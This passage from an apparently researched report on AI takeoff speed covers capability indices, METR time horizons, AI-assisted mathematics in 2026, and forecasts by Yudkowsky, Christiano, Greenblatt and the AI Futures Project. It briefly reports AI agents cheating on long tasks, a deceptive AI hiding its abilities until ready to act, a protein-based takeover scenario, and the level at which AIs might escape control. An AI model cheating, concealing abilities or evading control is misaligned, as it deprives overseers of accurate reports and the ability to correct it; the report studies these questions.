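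The pace has hardly changed since then. The index rose by nearly 15 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch's trend line, based on models up to Fable 5, reached 165 in early September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, but a one-point difference from the trend means little.

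The index's steady rise is the best evidence against a real steepening near the top. It kept rising at the same rate during the two years in which models went from below specialist level to solving famous open problems. That steady rise is also enough to explain the rapid climb on FrontierMath Tier 4, from 19% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The index rose by 13 points between those two models, which is about a year's ordinary progress.

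METR's results agree with Epoch's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 197 days over the whole record, and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure as of October 2026 as 129 days, with a likely range of 104 to 158. Epoch estimates that 5 points on its index correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double about every 130 days.

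The time horizon can't show what happened after models reached the hardest tasks, because METR has too few tasks that the newest models fail. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, so an apparent leap on long tasks could come partly from cheating.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, attributes the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of the computing budget, because a company can multiply a small budget quickly but not a large one. Epoch's index had shown no slowdown by September 2026.

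The steady average hides large differences between skills. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, with its GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The figures come from Lee, OpenAI, Adamczewski and Bloom, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
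| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, a set of open problems | 0% | 3% |

The model that almost completed FrontierMath Tier 4 was no better than its predecessor on one broad index. Its largest gain in coding was in efficiency, as it used about a third as much text to do the work. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on a version of Epoch's index limited to mathematics, but 164 on one limited to software engineering. At the recent rate, that gap equals about five months of progress. A leap in general ability should have raised all these scores together.

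These results all cover models that outsiders can test. Globaia summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which also covered unreleased models. METR called the risk of even faster acceleration "significant" and saw no clear bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

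### Placing people on the scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place groups of people on Epoch's scale, in a study it also posted on LessWrong in 2026. The study used the "Rosetta Stone" method behind the scale. It treated each group as another model, collected the group's published scores on the same benchmarks, and calculated its capability with the same formula.

| Group | Capability | When the best AI models reached this level |
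|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

Skilled generalists are educated people working outside their speciality, such as a biologist answering questions about physics. Most domain experts have or are studying for a doctorate in the subject. The top performers are a few exceptional individuals.

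The distance from expert to top performer is about two units, the same as from average human to expert. Models took roughly 15 months to cross the first unit above the average human and 13 months to cross the second. They are forecast to take about 31 months to cross the last two, with a 95% interval for reaching top performers of May 2027 to March 2028. The forecast extends a straight line through the three best models at each date, so it will be too late if progress speeds up near the top.

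So far, the index is on schedule. Judging by the models that appear on both scales, one unit of capability corresponds to about 18 points on Epoch's index. That would put a top performer near 182, 16 points above GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, AI would reach that score around November 2027.

In mathematics, though, the forecast is already out of date. The study described elite individual performance as "out of reach for now", partly because models still did badly on FrontierMath, where teams of specialists and outstanding students had together solved 35% of the problems they were given. Within months, models had solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and AI had helped to prove theorems that no person had proved.

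Part of the reason is that AI is better at mathematics than at other things, but the top-performer level is also poorly measured. It is based on two scores of 90%, one from the Olympiad medallist on MATH and one from a top player on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. o1 had already scored above 90% on MATH in 2024, so the high value of 4.53 probably comes mostly from GeoBench, which is weak evidence about when AI will match the best scientists.

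The other levels are uncertain too, because most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits and incentives. The researchers also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense that are easy for people and hard for AI. When they included those eight, the average human ranked above the experts, because average people had taken many of the common-sense tests while experts had mostly taken difficult scientific ones.

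A reader on LessWrong objected that the headline claims can't be true, since "the average human is still employable", and so are generalists and experts. The reader thought the labels obscured a simpler finding, already familiar from METR's work, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The researchers replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than the leading models. They agreed that this doesn't mean AI can replace experts at work, and plan to add harder tests and separate scales for different skills. The reader's criticism of the labels is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding that models moved along the scale at a steady pace.

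### What explains the discoveries of 2026?

The famous problems were solved within about six months, while Epoch's index rose in a straight line. The frontier effect predicts this, and the order in which the problems were solved also fits. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But many mathematicians had published partial results on the unit distance conjecture and two others. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of all, came last.

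But most of the tests in the index have known answers, so the index could miss a sudden gain in research ability. The best evidence for such a gain comes from FrontierMath Erdős. With one attempt per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four slightly older models solved none. In further attempts, Astra solved the same two problems eight times out of eight, each time for less than $300. On these two problems, success went from rare or impossible to almost certain within one generation of models.

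A steady gain in general ability can produce a jump like this on any problem that was just beyond the previous model. If Astra's general ability had risen sharply, it should have solved many of the other problems too, but it solved only three more after many further attempts. The result therefore fits the frontier effect at least as well as it fits a real steepening.

The same experiment shows how much the number of attempts matters. Astra solved two problems in the original run, which cost about $20,000. By the time Adamczewski and Bloom had spent over $220,000, it had solved five. One of the new ones was a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, at age 18. Another two took three attempts each. Astra also failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, so its average chance of solving one of them in a single attempt is probably below 2%.

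Yet if each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and 10,000 try independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours in total, as much as 440 people work in a year. Few mathematical problems get that much human work in a decade, so this result strongly favours the quantity explanation.

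However, sheer numbers may not have been essential. On 20 November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the same problem, also with AI's help. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the September result shows more about how much work AI can do than about how inventive it is.

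The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is the hardest case to explain as a small lead over other people. But a mathematician and an AI produced the proof together, so it doesn't measure what AI can do alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician, Alpöge, guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

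That suggestion is evidence of insight, but the rest of the proof is evidence of an ability to do an enormous amount of work. It takes up about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until mathematicians understand the argument, nobody can say how much of it depended on new ideas and how much on that ability.

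Elliptic curves are a clearer case of quantity. These are equations whose "rank" measures how rich their supply of fractional solutions is. Mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28 in 2006, and the record reached 29 only in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

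Three steps in a few months is much faster than one step in 18 years, but the searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record-breaking curves can't prove that they don't.

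## Which arguments about takeoff speed depend on the slope?

Between 2024 and 2026, AI scores on Epoch AI's index rose steadily, while AI systems began solving famous open problems within a few months of one another. A forecaster could cite the index as evidence for a gradual takeoff, or the solutions as evidence for a sudden one. Four common arguments about takeoff speed rely on the slope near human level, but they need different measures of it, so which evidence matters depends on the argument.

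### How much warning would society get?

If the human range is narrow, society would have little time to watch AI fail, pass laws and test safety methods between the arrival of useful AI and dangerous AI. According to the forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom argues that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity could coordinate and work out how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

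The calculation is a single division:

warning time = distance from useful AI to dangerous AI / speed at which AI covers it

Estimating a warning time by dividing a gap in IQ points by a growth rate in effective compute requires a conversion between the two units. The rough conversion proposed so far, 25 to 100 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, is uncertain by a factor of four, and so is any warning time based on it.

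Measuring the pace of progress and the remaining distance in the same unit does not guarantee a sensible forecast. In programming contests, OpenAI's models rose from the 62nd percentile to the 99.8th in the last three months of 2024. At that pace, they would have covered the remaining 0.2 percentile points in about twelve hours. In rating points, they had gained nearly 1,500 and had almost 1,300 to go, which suggests a wait of less than three months. OpenAI's system beat the best human team at the world finals nine months later, so both forecasts were too short, but the percentile forecast was much further off.

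Forecasting warning time requires a scale whose steps are equal, as they are in ratings but not in percentiles. The scale must also continue past the best human, since AI may become dangerous only beyond that point. A relative measure based on human performance doesn't extend that far.

The human range is also only a proxy for the distance that matters to takeoff speed. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of an online discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman expects less than a year between broadly human-level AI and an intelligence explosion. But he also expects AI to produce a great deal of economic value before then, because systems with weaker general intelligence can make up for it with vast experience. On this forecast, the first valuable systems would give much more warning than the arrival of human-level AI would.

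The capability an AI needs to be dangerous can also change, because it depends partly on how good its opponents' defences are. Suppose an AI is 20 points short of being able to break into well-protected computers, and gains 14 points a year. It gets there in about 17 months if the defences stay the same, but takes two years if better tools strengthen them by four points a year.

Early AI could also make each year of warning more valuable. If it lets safety researchers work ten times as fast, they can do a decade's work in one year. With a wide range, AI good enough to do safety research would exist for longer before dangerous AI does. But the benefit shrinks if the same systems speed up the arrival of dangerous AI as much as they speed up safety work.

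### Does a better AI researcher build a still better one?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats Good's intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment, where the return is how much more ability results when an AI uses its ability to improve AI.

He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on a number called k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose each time and then levelled off. After one further pull of twelve inches, k passed 1 and the level kept climbing until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI works like uranium, but he uses k to separate three possible futures:

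- If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, much as people have reinvested their inventions to produce economic growth.
- If k is far above 1 and each round is short, an intelligence explosion follows.

The length of each round matters as much as the return. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. For an AI, waiting for a new chip factory takes a long time, but rewriting its own software could be quick. A return of 0.1% an hour, reinvested for a year, multiplies the original investment about 6,300 times, far more than an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year.

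We can't infer k, the ratio of each round's improvement to the previous round's, from an AI's lead over humans. Suppose two AIs are each ten times as good as the best human researcher, and each improves by 10 units in its first round of work on itself. If each round brings the first AI half as much improvement as the one before, its total improvement will never exceed 20 units. If each round brings the second AI 20% more, its total improvement reaches about 260 units after ten rounds and keeps growing.

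Yudkowsky describes a future in which developers build a machine as able as John von Neumann, but it does much less interesting work than the real von Neumann did because the easy discoveries are gone. In this scenario, millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one. If returns grow as the logarithm of the work put in, a million units of work produce about 14 units of improvement, and putting those 14 units into the next round of work adds practically nothing to the returns.

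An intelligence explosion might also start with an AI no more capable than humans. Natural selection can't write a computer program, but it produced human intelligence by trying vast numbers of random changes. An AI less able than a computer scientist might likewise improve itself by testing far more ideas than people can, and use each improvement in its next search. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an explosion requires much less than Good's condition, a machine far better than every human at all intellectual work. In 2013 he guessed that the threshold was well below an AI version of von Neumann that thinks faster and does more at once.

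So the self-improvement argument depends on an absolute measure of how much AI research improves for each improvement in the AI doing it. How far people have already got still matters in one way, because an AI that passes the human frontier may find more left to gain, as in Cunningham and Shetty's model. But that effect depends on how many useful discoveries lie beyond the frontier, not on how far ahead of people the AI is.

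Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns partly on human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each advance apparently wasn't far harder to reach than the last. Brains also grew fourfold while their design improved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient design should have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy.

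This is good evidence that more intelligence kept benefiting our ancestors, but reproductive success is relative. A person slightly smarter than their rivals might have had many more children, so evolution could have kept enlarging brains even if the extra tissue added little absolute problem-solving ability. Part of the growth in brain size may have come from this kind of competition, but nobody knows how much.

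Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on a limited supply of food, but data centres have neither constraint. This weakens the common argument that AI should meet diminishing returns at about our level because evolution would otherwise have made us smarter. The history of science is a stronger reason to expect diminishing returns. Yudkowsky notes that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He blames the social organisation of science, but acknowledges that later discoveries may be harder.

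Even the shape of the returns depends on the measure. Suppose each round of research halves an AI's error rate:

| Round | Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps it can complete with an even chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 25 points | 2.4 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 5.2 |
| 3 | 93.75% | 6.25 points | 10.7 |

With each new AI, the gain in accuracy halves, while the length of task it can handle roughly doubles. Both measures are absolute, yet accuracy seems to point to slowing progress and task length to an intelligence explosion. To estimate k, researchers have to measure how much faster the improved AI improves the next one.

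### How far ahead must the leader be?

A lead can be valuable even when it is tiny in absolute terms. If two firms trade on the same news and one reads it a second sooner, the faster firm can take every bargain. An AI project might win contracts, markets or a war in the same way, without being much more capable than its closest rival, so this argument depends on a relative measure of capability.

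But the project has to be ahead of its competitors, who will have AI too. Passing the best human is a poor sign of strategic advantage if everyone can use an AI that is nearly as good. Stockfish would beat Magnus Carlsen in almost any match, but if Carlsen could consult his own copy, nearly every game would end in a draw. Likewise, an AI that finds far more software flaws than any unaided programmer would gain little against defenders who had already used last month's model to find most of the same flaws.

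In a debate that began in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky argues that the answer depends on how easily improvements spread. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had produced. By contrast, our ancestors moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes behind their better brains never spread to chimpanzees.

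AI projects could resemble either case. The leader can stay ahead if systems are too different for one project's improvements to work in another, or if companies keep their methods secret, but rivals catch up if they can easily copy or buy improvements. A company may profit more from selling an innovation widely than from keeping it to itself. Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single leader, but he took the alternative more seriously because chess programs improved quickly after their makers began sharing code.

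The absolute slope matters here because it determines how much a head start is worth:

lead in ability = lead in time × speed of progress

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a company seven days ahead leads by about 0.3 points. If AI progressed a hundred times as fast, a seven-day lead would be 27 points, about one and a half times the gap between a skilled generalist and an expert. Yudkowsky expects a single winner mainly because he expects such high returns. A slope that was steep only in comparisons with unaided humans would not widen a company's lead in this way.

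The leader also needs enough absolute ability to turn its lead into power. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI works out how to predict protein shapes, orders custom proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem in 2020 without giving the company anything like that power. AlphaFold does only one thing, so it is a weak test of a scenario about general AI, but it shows that being far ahead at one step is not enough when the other steps remain hard.

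### Would the world see a sudden jump?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That version would increase economic growth and military power almost as much, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

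Scott Alexander's summary of the later dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives Christiano's forecast in a testable form. Christiano predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

A worked example in the discussion of the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows what this requires. It assumes AI can completely replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table extends the example to other growth rates and leaves out growth in human output.

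| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If AI output triples every year, total output nearly doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and a little human growth completes the doubling. If AI output grows tenfold each year, there is hardly any warning in the economic statistics. AI output grows at a constant rate in every case. Total output accelerates without any steepening at human level, because AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and later dominates it.

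Yudkowsky's main counterexample to Christiano is the evolution of humans. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees with no dramatic result, then quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who built spaceships and nuclear weapons. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements in those abilities unused. He argues that AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they will make such improvements as soon as they find them. He therefore expects weaker systems to get the easy gains first, leaving too few for a later system to make a large jump by getting them all at once.

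Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it opened one, but few companies would make that mistake. Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people were general enough to do it too, so some designs must produce a wide range of abilities at once. His argument shows that such designs exist, but not that developers will reach one in a single step.

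His other reply is that progress may look smooth afterwards, once people know which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look smooth to anyone living through it. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Historians could later draw one smooth curve through both years.

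Supporters of the measurement hypothesis use the same reasoning to argue that a sudden lead over humanity doesn't prove a sudden rise in ability, while Yudkowsky uses it to argue that even a steady rise could change the world suddenly. Both can be right, and the discoveries of 2026 fit both. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that people who picture intelligence as running only from the village idiot to Einstein see AI as stuck, even while it moves steadily through levels comparable to a spider's, a lizard's and a mouse's.

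The dispute over whether AI progress will be smooth or sudden is testable only if people choose the measure in advance, as Christiano did with world output. Otherwise, someone may always be able to find a smooth curve afterwards, and anyone looking for a jump can find a measure that jumps. Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's choice because regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy, and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman disputes the point about regulation. He puts the American software industry at close to half a trillion dollars a year and says governments hardly regulate how it does its work.

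Shulman also said that a huge break in the trend on automated programming or Putnam mathematics contest problems would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The break would have to come from one group's discovery rather than greater spending, and have far more impact than the invention of the transformer. Yudkowsky agreed that his view made such breaks more likely, mainly close to the end. Shulman thought past software data showed few leaps as large as ten years' progress in one.

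AlphaGo's leap is the closest historical case to the break Shulman described, although DeepMind's much greater spending, which Shulman points to, explains part of it. Reasoning models are the best recent candidate, but the pace of progress on Epoch AI's broad index little more than doubled when they arrived, and Google DeepMind matched OpenAI's reasoning results at the Mathematical Olympiad within a year. That falls well short of such a break, though it doesn't rule out a larger jump later.

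| Argument | Quantity needed | Measure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Distance from useful to dangerous AI, and the speed of covering it | Absolute, with meaningful distances beyond the best human |
| Self-improvement | Further improvement gained from each improvement, and the time each round takes | Absolute |
| Strategic advantage | Lead over rival AIs and over people using AI | Relative, plus enough absolute ability to use the lead |
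| Visible discontinuity | Size of the jump in a chosen result, such as world output | Either, if chosen in advance |

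## How do takeoff forecasts extend the human range beyond its top?

To predict when takeoff will happen, forecasters need to estimate how far AI is from superintelligence and how fast it will close that gap. Nobody has observed an AI researcher far better than the best human, so several leading forecasts extrapolate from differences between human researchers. They estimate how far the best researcher is ahead of a typical one, then set higher levels of ability at multiples of that distance above the best.

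### Twice the gap between the median and the best

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company to superintelligence in late 2027. For the last part of the scenario, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones and estimates how much each would speed up progress in AI software.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone |
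|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work, 30 times as fast and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, on the same terms | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with a lead over the best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median | November 2027 | 250 times |
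| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, with a similar lead over the best professionals | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

The forecast measures these leads on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median, a superintelligent researcher is 13.7 times (3.7²) as good as the best and about 50 times (3.7³) as good as the median.

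Small changes in the ratio therefore change the milestone a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. Their median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. A ratio of 3.25 puts the superintelligent researcher at 34 times the median, while 6.25 puts it at 244 times.

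The ruler is also relative, because it depends on who works at the company. If a company hired hundreds of weaker researchers, its median would fall and the gap between the median and the best researcher would widen. An AI would then have to be better to count as superintelligent, even though the best researcher hadn't improved.

The same gap determines how long the climb takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies AI's research skill by a fixed factor. In one of their cases, people working without AI need 10 years to build the equal of a median researcher and 5 more to build the equal of the best. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling, so twice the gap takes 1.17 doublings:

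15 × 2^1.17 − 15 ≈ 19 years

AI would be doing the research by then, which shortens those 19 years to about four months. But if people needed 10 years rather than 5 to get from the median to the best, the next step would take them 60 years. The forecast's 80% range for this step is 2.3 to 380 years of human work. Because the forecast uses a fixed factor, it doesn't allow for the slope to change at the top of the human range.

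### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, later replaced many of these estimates with a simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It tracks coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

The model assumes that taste is lognormal among people, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve and each SD multiplies it by the same factor. Its original settings give the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. Each SD is then worth a factor of about 1.53. An AI gains SDs in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute, and the model converts them into taste at the same rate:

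AI's taste = 1.53^(SDs above the median researcher)

A superintelligent researcher is therefore 9.3 SD above the median. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 100 billion billion would be that good. One reader of the model wrote that they had no idea whether somebody nine SD up would have ideas 50 times better. A member of the project replied that the model includes a ceiling on taste, so taste grows more slowly far above the human range. They added that the exponential is a good approximation only around that range.

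A company's average research taste can still improve at an increasing rate as AI crosses the human range, because the AI's judgement replaces only that of the researchers it surpasses. The table assumes that every researcher relies on the AI's judgement whenever it is better than their own.

| AI's position, in SDs from the median | AI's taste | Company's average taste | Gain over the previous row |
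|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.66 | 1.11 | – |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 30% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 47% |
| 3 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 52% |
| 4 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 52% |

The AI's taste rises by about 53% at every step. The company gains little while the AI replaces its weakest researchers, and almost the full amount once the AI surpasses nearly everyone. Research would then accelerate within the human range even though the AI kept improving at the same rate, and the acceleration would be almost over when the AI matched the best human.

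What happens next depends on a race between taste and the difficulty of finding new ideas. If computing power stays fixed and other inputs no longer matter, the model reduces to:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

Here m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If m is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, but if m is 0.8 instead, each takes 15% longer. The project calls the first case a "taste-only singularity", an explosion that better taste alone can sustain until it nears physical limits.

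Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, chose settings that produced such an explosion in 38% of simulations. With those settings, the model's estimated chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year was 26%, which Lifland raised to 30% after considering what the model leaves out. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when AI will automate coding.

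### Twelve answers about the top of the range

The project also used a survey of 12 people to test directly whether the slope steepens near the top. It compared the taste gained per SD from the 90th percentile to the top researcher with the gain per SD from the median to the top researcher. A ratio above 1 would mean the slope is steeper near the top. The median ratio was 1.01 for an assumed field of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a field of 100.

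This fits a constant slope, but it is a weak test because the two stretches overlap. In a field of 1,000, the top researcher is about 3.1 SD above the median, and 1.8 of those SDs lie above the 90th percentile. Even if each SD above that percentile added twice as many doublings of taste as each SD below it, the ratio would be only about 1.26.

Twelve answers are too few to reliably detect a difference that small. If individual answers typically varied by a factor of 1.5 either way, their median could easily be wrong by a third. The answers were also judgements about colleagues rather than measurements of what anyone achieved. The project member who reported the figures advised taking them "with a huge grain of salt". The figures are mild evidence against a very large jump in the slope among good AI researchers, but they provide almost no evidence about minds more capable than the best researchers.

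### What ten times the effective compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the slope for the period after AI has fully automated AI research in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, June 2025). He guessed that each tenfold increase in effective compute would let developers run three times as many copies of an AI, each 1.25 times as fast and more skilled. He gave two versions of the gain in skill, a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession or about 1.2 standard deviations.

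Rank has an obvious meaning up to the best human. An AI that goes from 1,000th best to 50th best has improved 20-fold. To extend the scale past first place, Greenblatt imagines several Earths. An AI that improves 20-fold from first place would equal the best person across 20 Earths.

He based the SD figure on four comparisons.

| Evidence | What he compared | SDs per tenfold increase in compute |
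|---|---|---|
| Exams | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 1 |
| Programming and mathematics contests | o1-preview, o1 and o3 | About 1 |
| Human brains | Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero at two points in its training | 2 to 4 |

GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Its gains ranged from 0.5 SD on the SAT to 1.9 SD on a calculus exam. The contest estimate assumes that developers gave each reasoning model about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last, which is uncertain for the first step. Based on OpenAI's published Codeforces percentiles, the two steps were about 0.9 and 1.6 SD, which is less even than Greenblatt's round figure suggests. Measured by rank, the steps were 3.5-fold and 55-fold, which supports his view that this progress is more even in SDs than in rank.

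The brain estimate is much more speculative. One SD of brain volume is about 12%, so a tenfold increase equals about 20 SD. If each SD of volume goes with 0.3 SD of IQ, the total is 6 SD of IQ. But the correlation comes from people whose brains differ by a few tens of per cent, and it doesn't show that making a brain larger causes the whole gain. Greenblatt halves the figure in one version because a larger AI also needs more training data.

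AlphaGo Zero needed less than three times as much training to surpass the best human Go player as it did to reach about the level of the 1,000th-best. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in one training run can make progress look faster than it is.

He gives most weight to the record of language models, but chose 1.2 rather than 1. He later explained that an AI able to automate AI research has probably reached a stage where returns are higher. He also expects returns to move towards the brain figure once AI is far more capable than people. His estimate of 1.2 therefore already includes a modest steepening.

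### Two tails and two superintelligences

The two versions agree only over a short range. On a normal curve, an AI that climbs 1.2 SD from about the top 6% of a profession reaches the top 0.3%, a 20-fold improvement in rank. Each further SD improves rank by a larger factor than the last, so a 1.2 SD climb from the level of the best person in a field of 2 million is a 1,000-fold improvement.

Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after full automation. That year produces very different AIs under the two versions:

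| | Rank version | SD version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in skill | About 10^8 in rank | 7.2 SD |
| Number of Earths needed to find a human equal in AI research | About 10^7 | More than 10^21 |
| SDs above the best human | About 2.5 | About 6 |

The choice of tail may determine whether ordinary safeguards still work. Greenblatt thinks AIs 4 SD above the human range might just barely be controllable if developers also limited their speed and numbers and people audited them heavily. At 6 SD, with the speed and numbers he expects, he thinks they would probably be uncontrollable. We can't determine which tail to use from evidence in the human range.

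Greenblatt thinks the SD version probably predicts progress that is too fast near the best humans, because in practice AI has often taken a long time to cross that part of the range. He expects the rank version to be too slow beyond the best humans, though again only probably. In Go, for example, he thinks the best program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. He puts such a program three to eight tenfold increases in effective compute above the level at which AI first beat the best human.

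The Go example is less decisive against the rank version than it sounds. Under that version, three tenfold increases would produce a program equal to the best player on 8,000 Earths, which would be far too low. Eight would produce one equal to the best player on 26 billion Earths. The rank version would then be wrong only if, as Greenblatt suspects, even that many people would not include a good enough player.

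Following his advice means using rank near the top of the human range and SDs above it. Around 4 SD above the median, a 20-fold improvement in rank equals only about 0.7 SD, so the slope would rise from 0.7 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase as AI passes the best humans. This is a mild form of the steep-top hypothesis, with the steep part just above the human range instead of just below Einstein.

Greenblatt also describes a method that needs no conversion from compute. Developers could record how long AI takes to get from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. If that takes two years, and automation then brings five years' worth of progress in one year, AI would cover 2.5 more gaps of the same size. At about 3 SD per gap, it would gain 7.5 SD, close to his other estimate. This method is useful because it relies on AI's rate of progress through the upper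 part of the human range, but nobody can apply it until AI has crossed that part.

### How much faster would research go?

Tom Davidson estimates how much faster AI would do research, whereas Redwood Research estimates how skilled it would be. Discussing the 2025 forecast he made with Houlden, Davidson explained that it starts from small differences between people. Perhaps a researcher who is one standard deviation (SD) better speeds up progress as much as tripling the number of researchers would, making it 1.5 times as fast. Davidson then assumes that each further SD also multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5, even above the best human.

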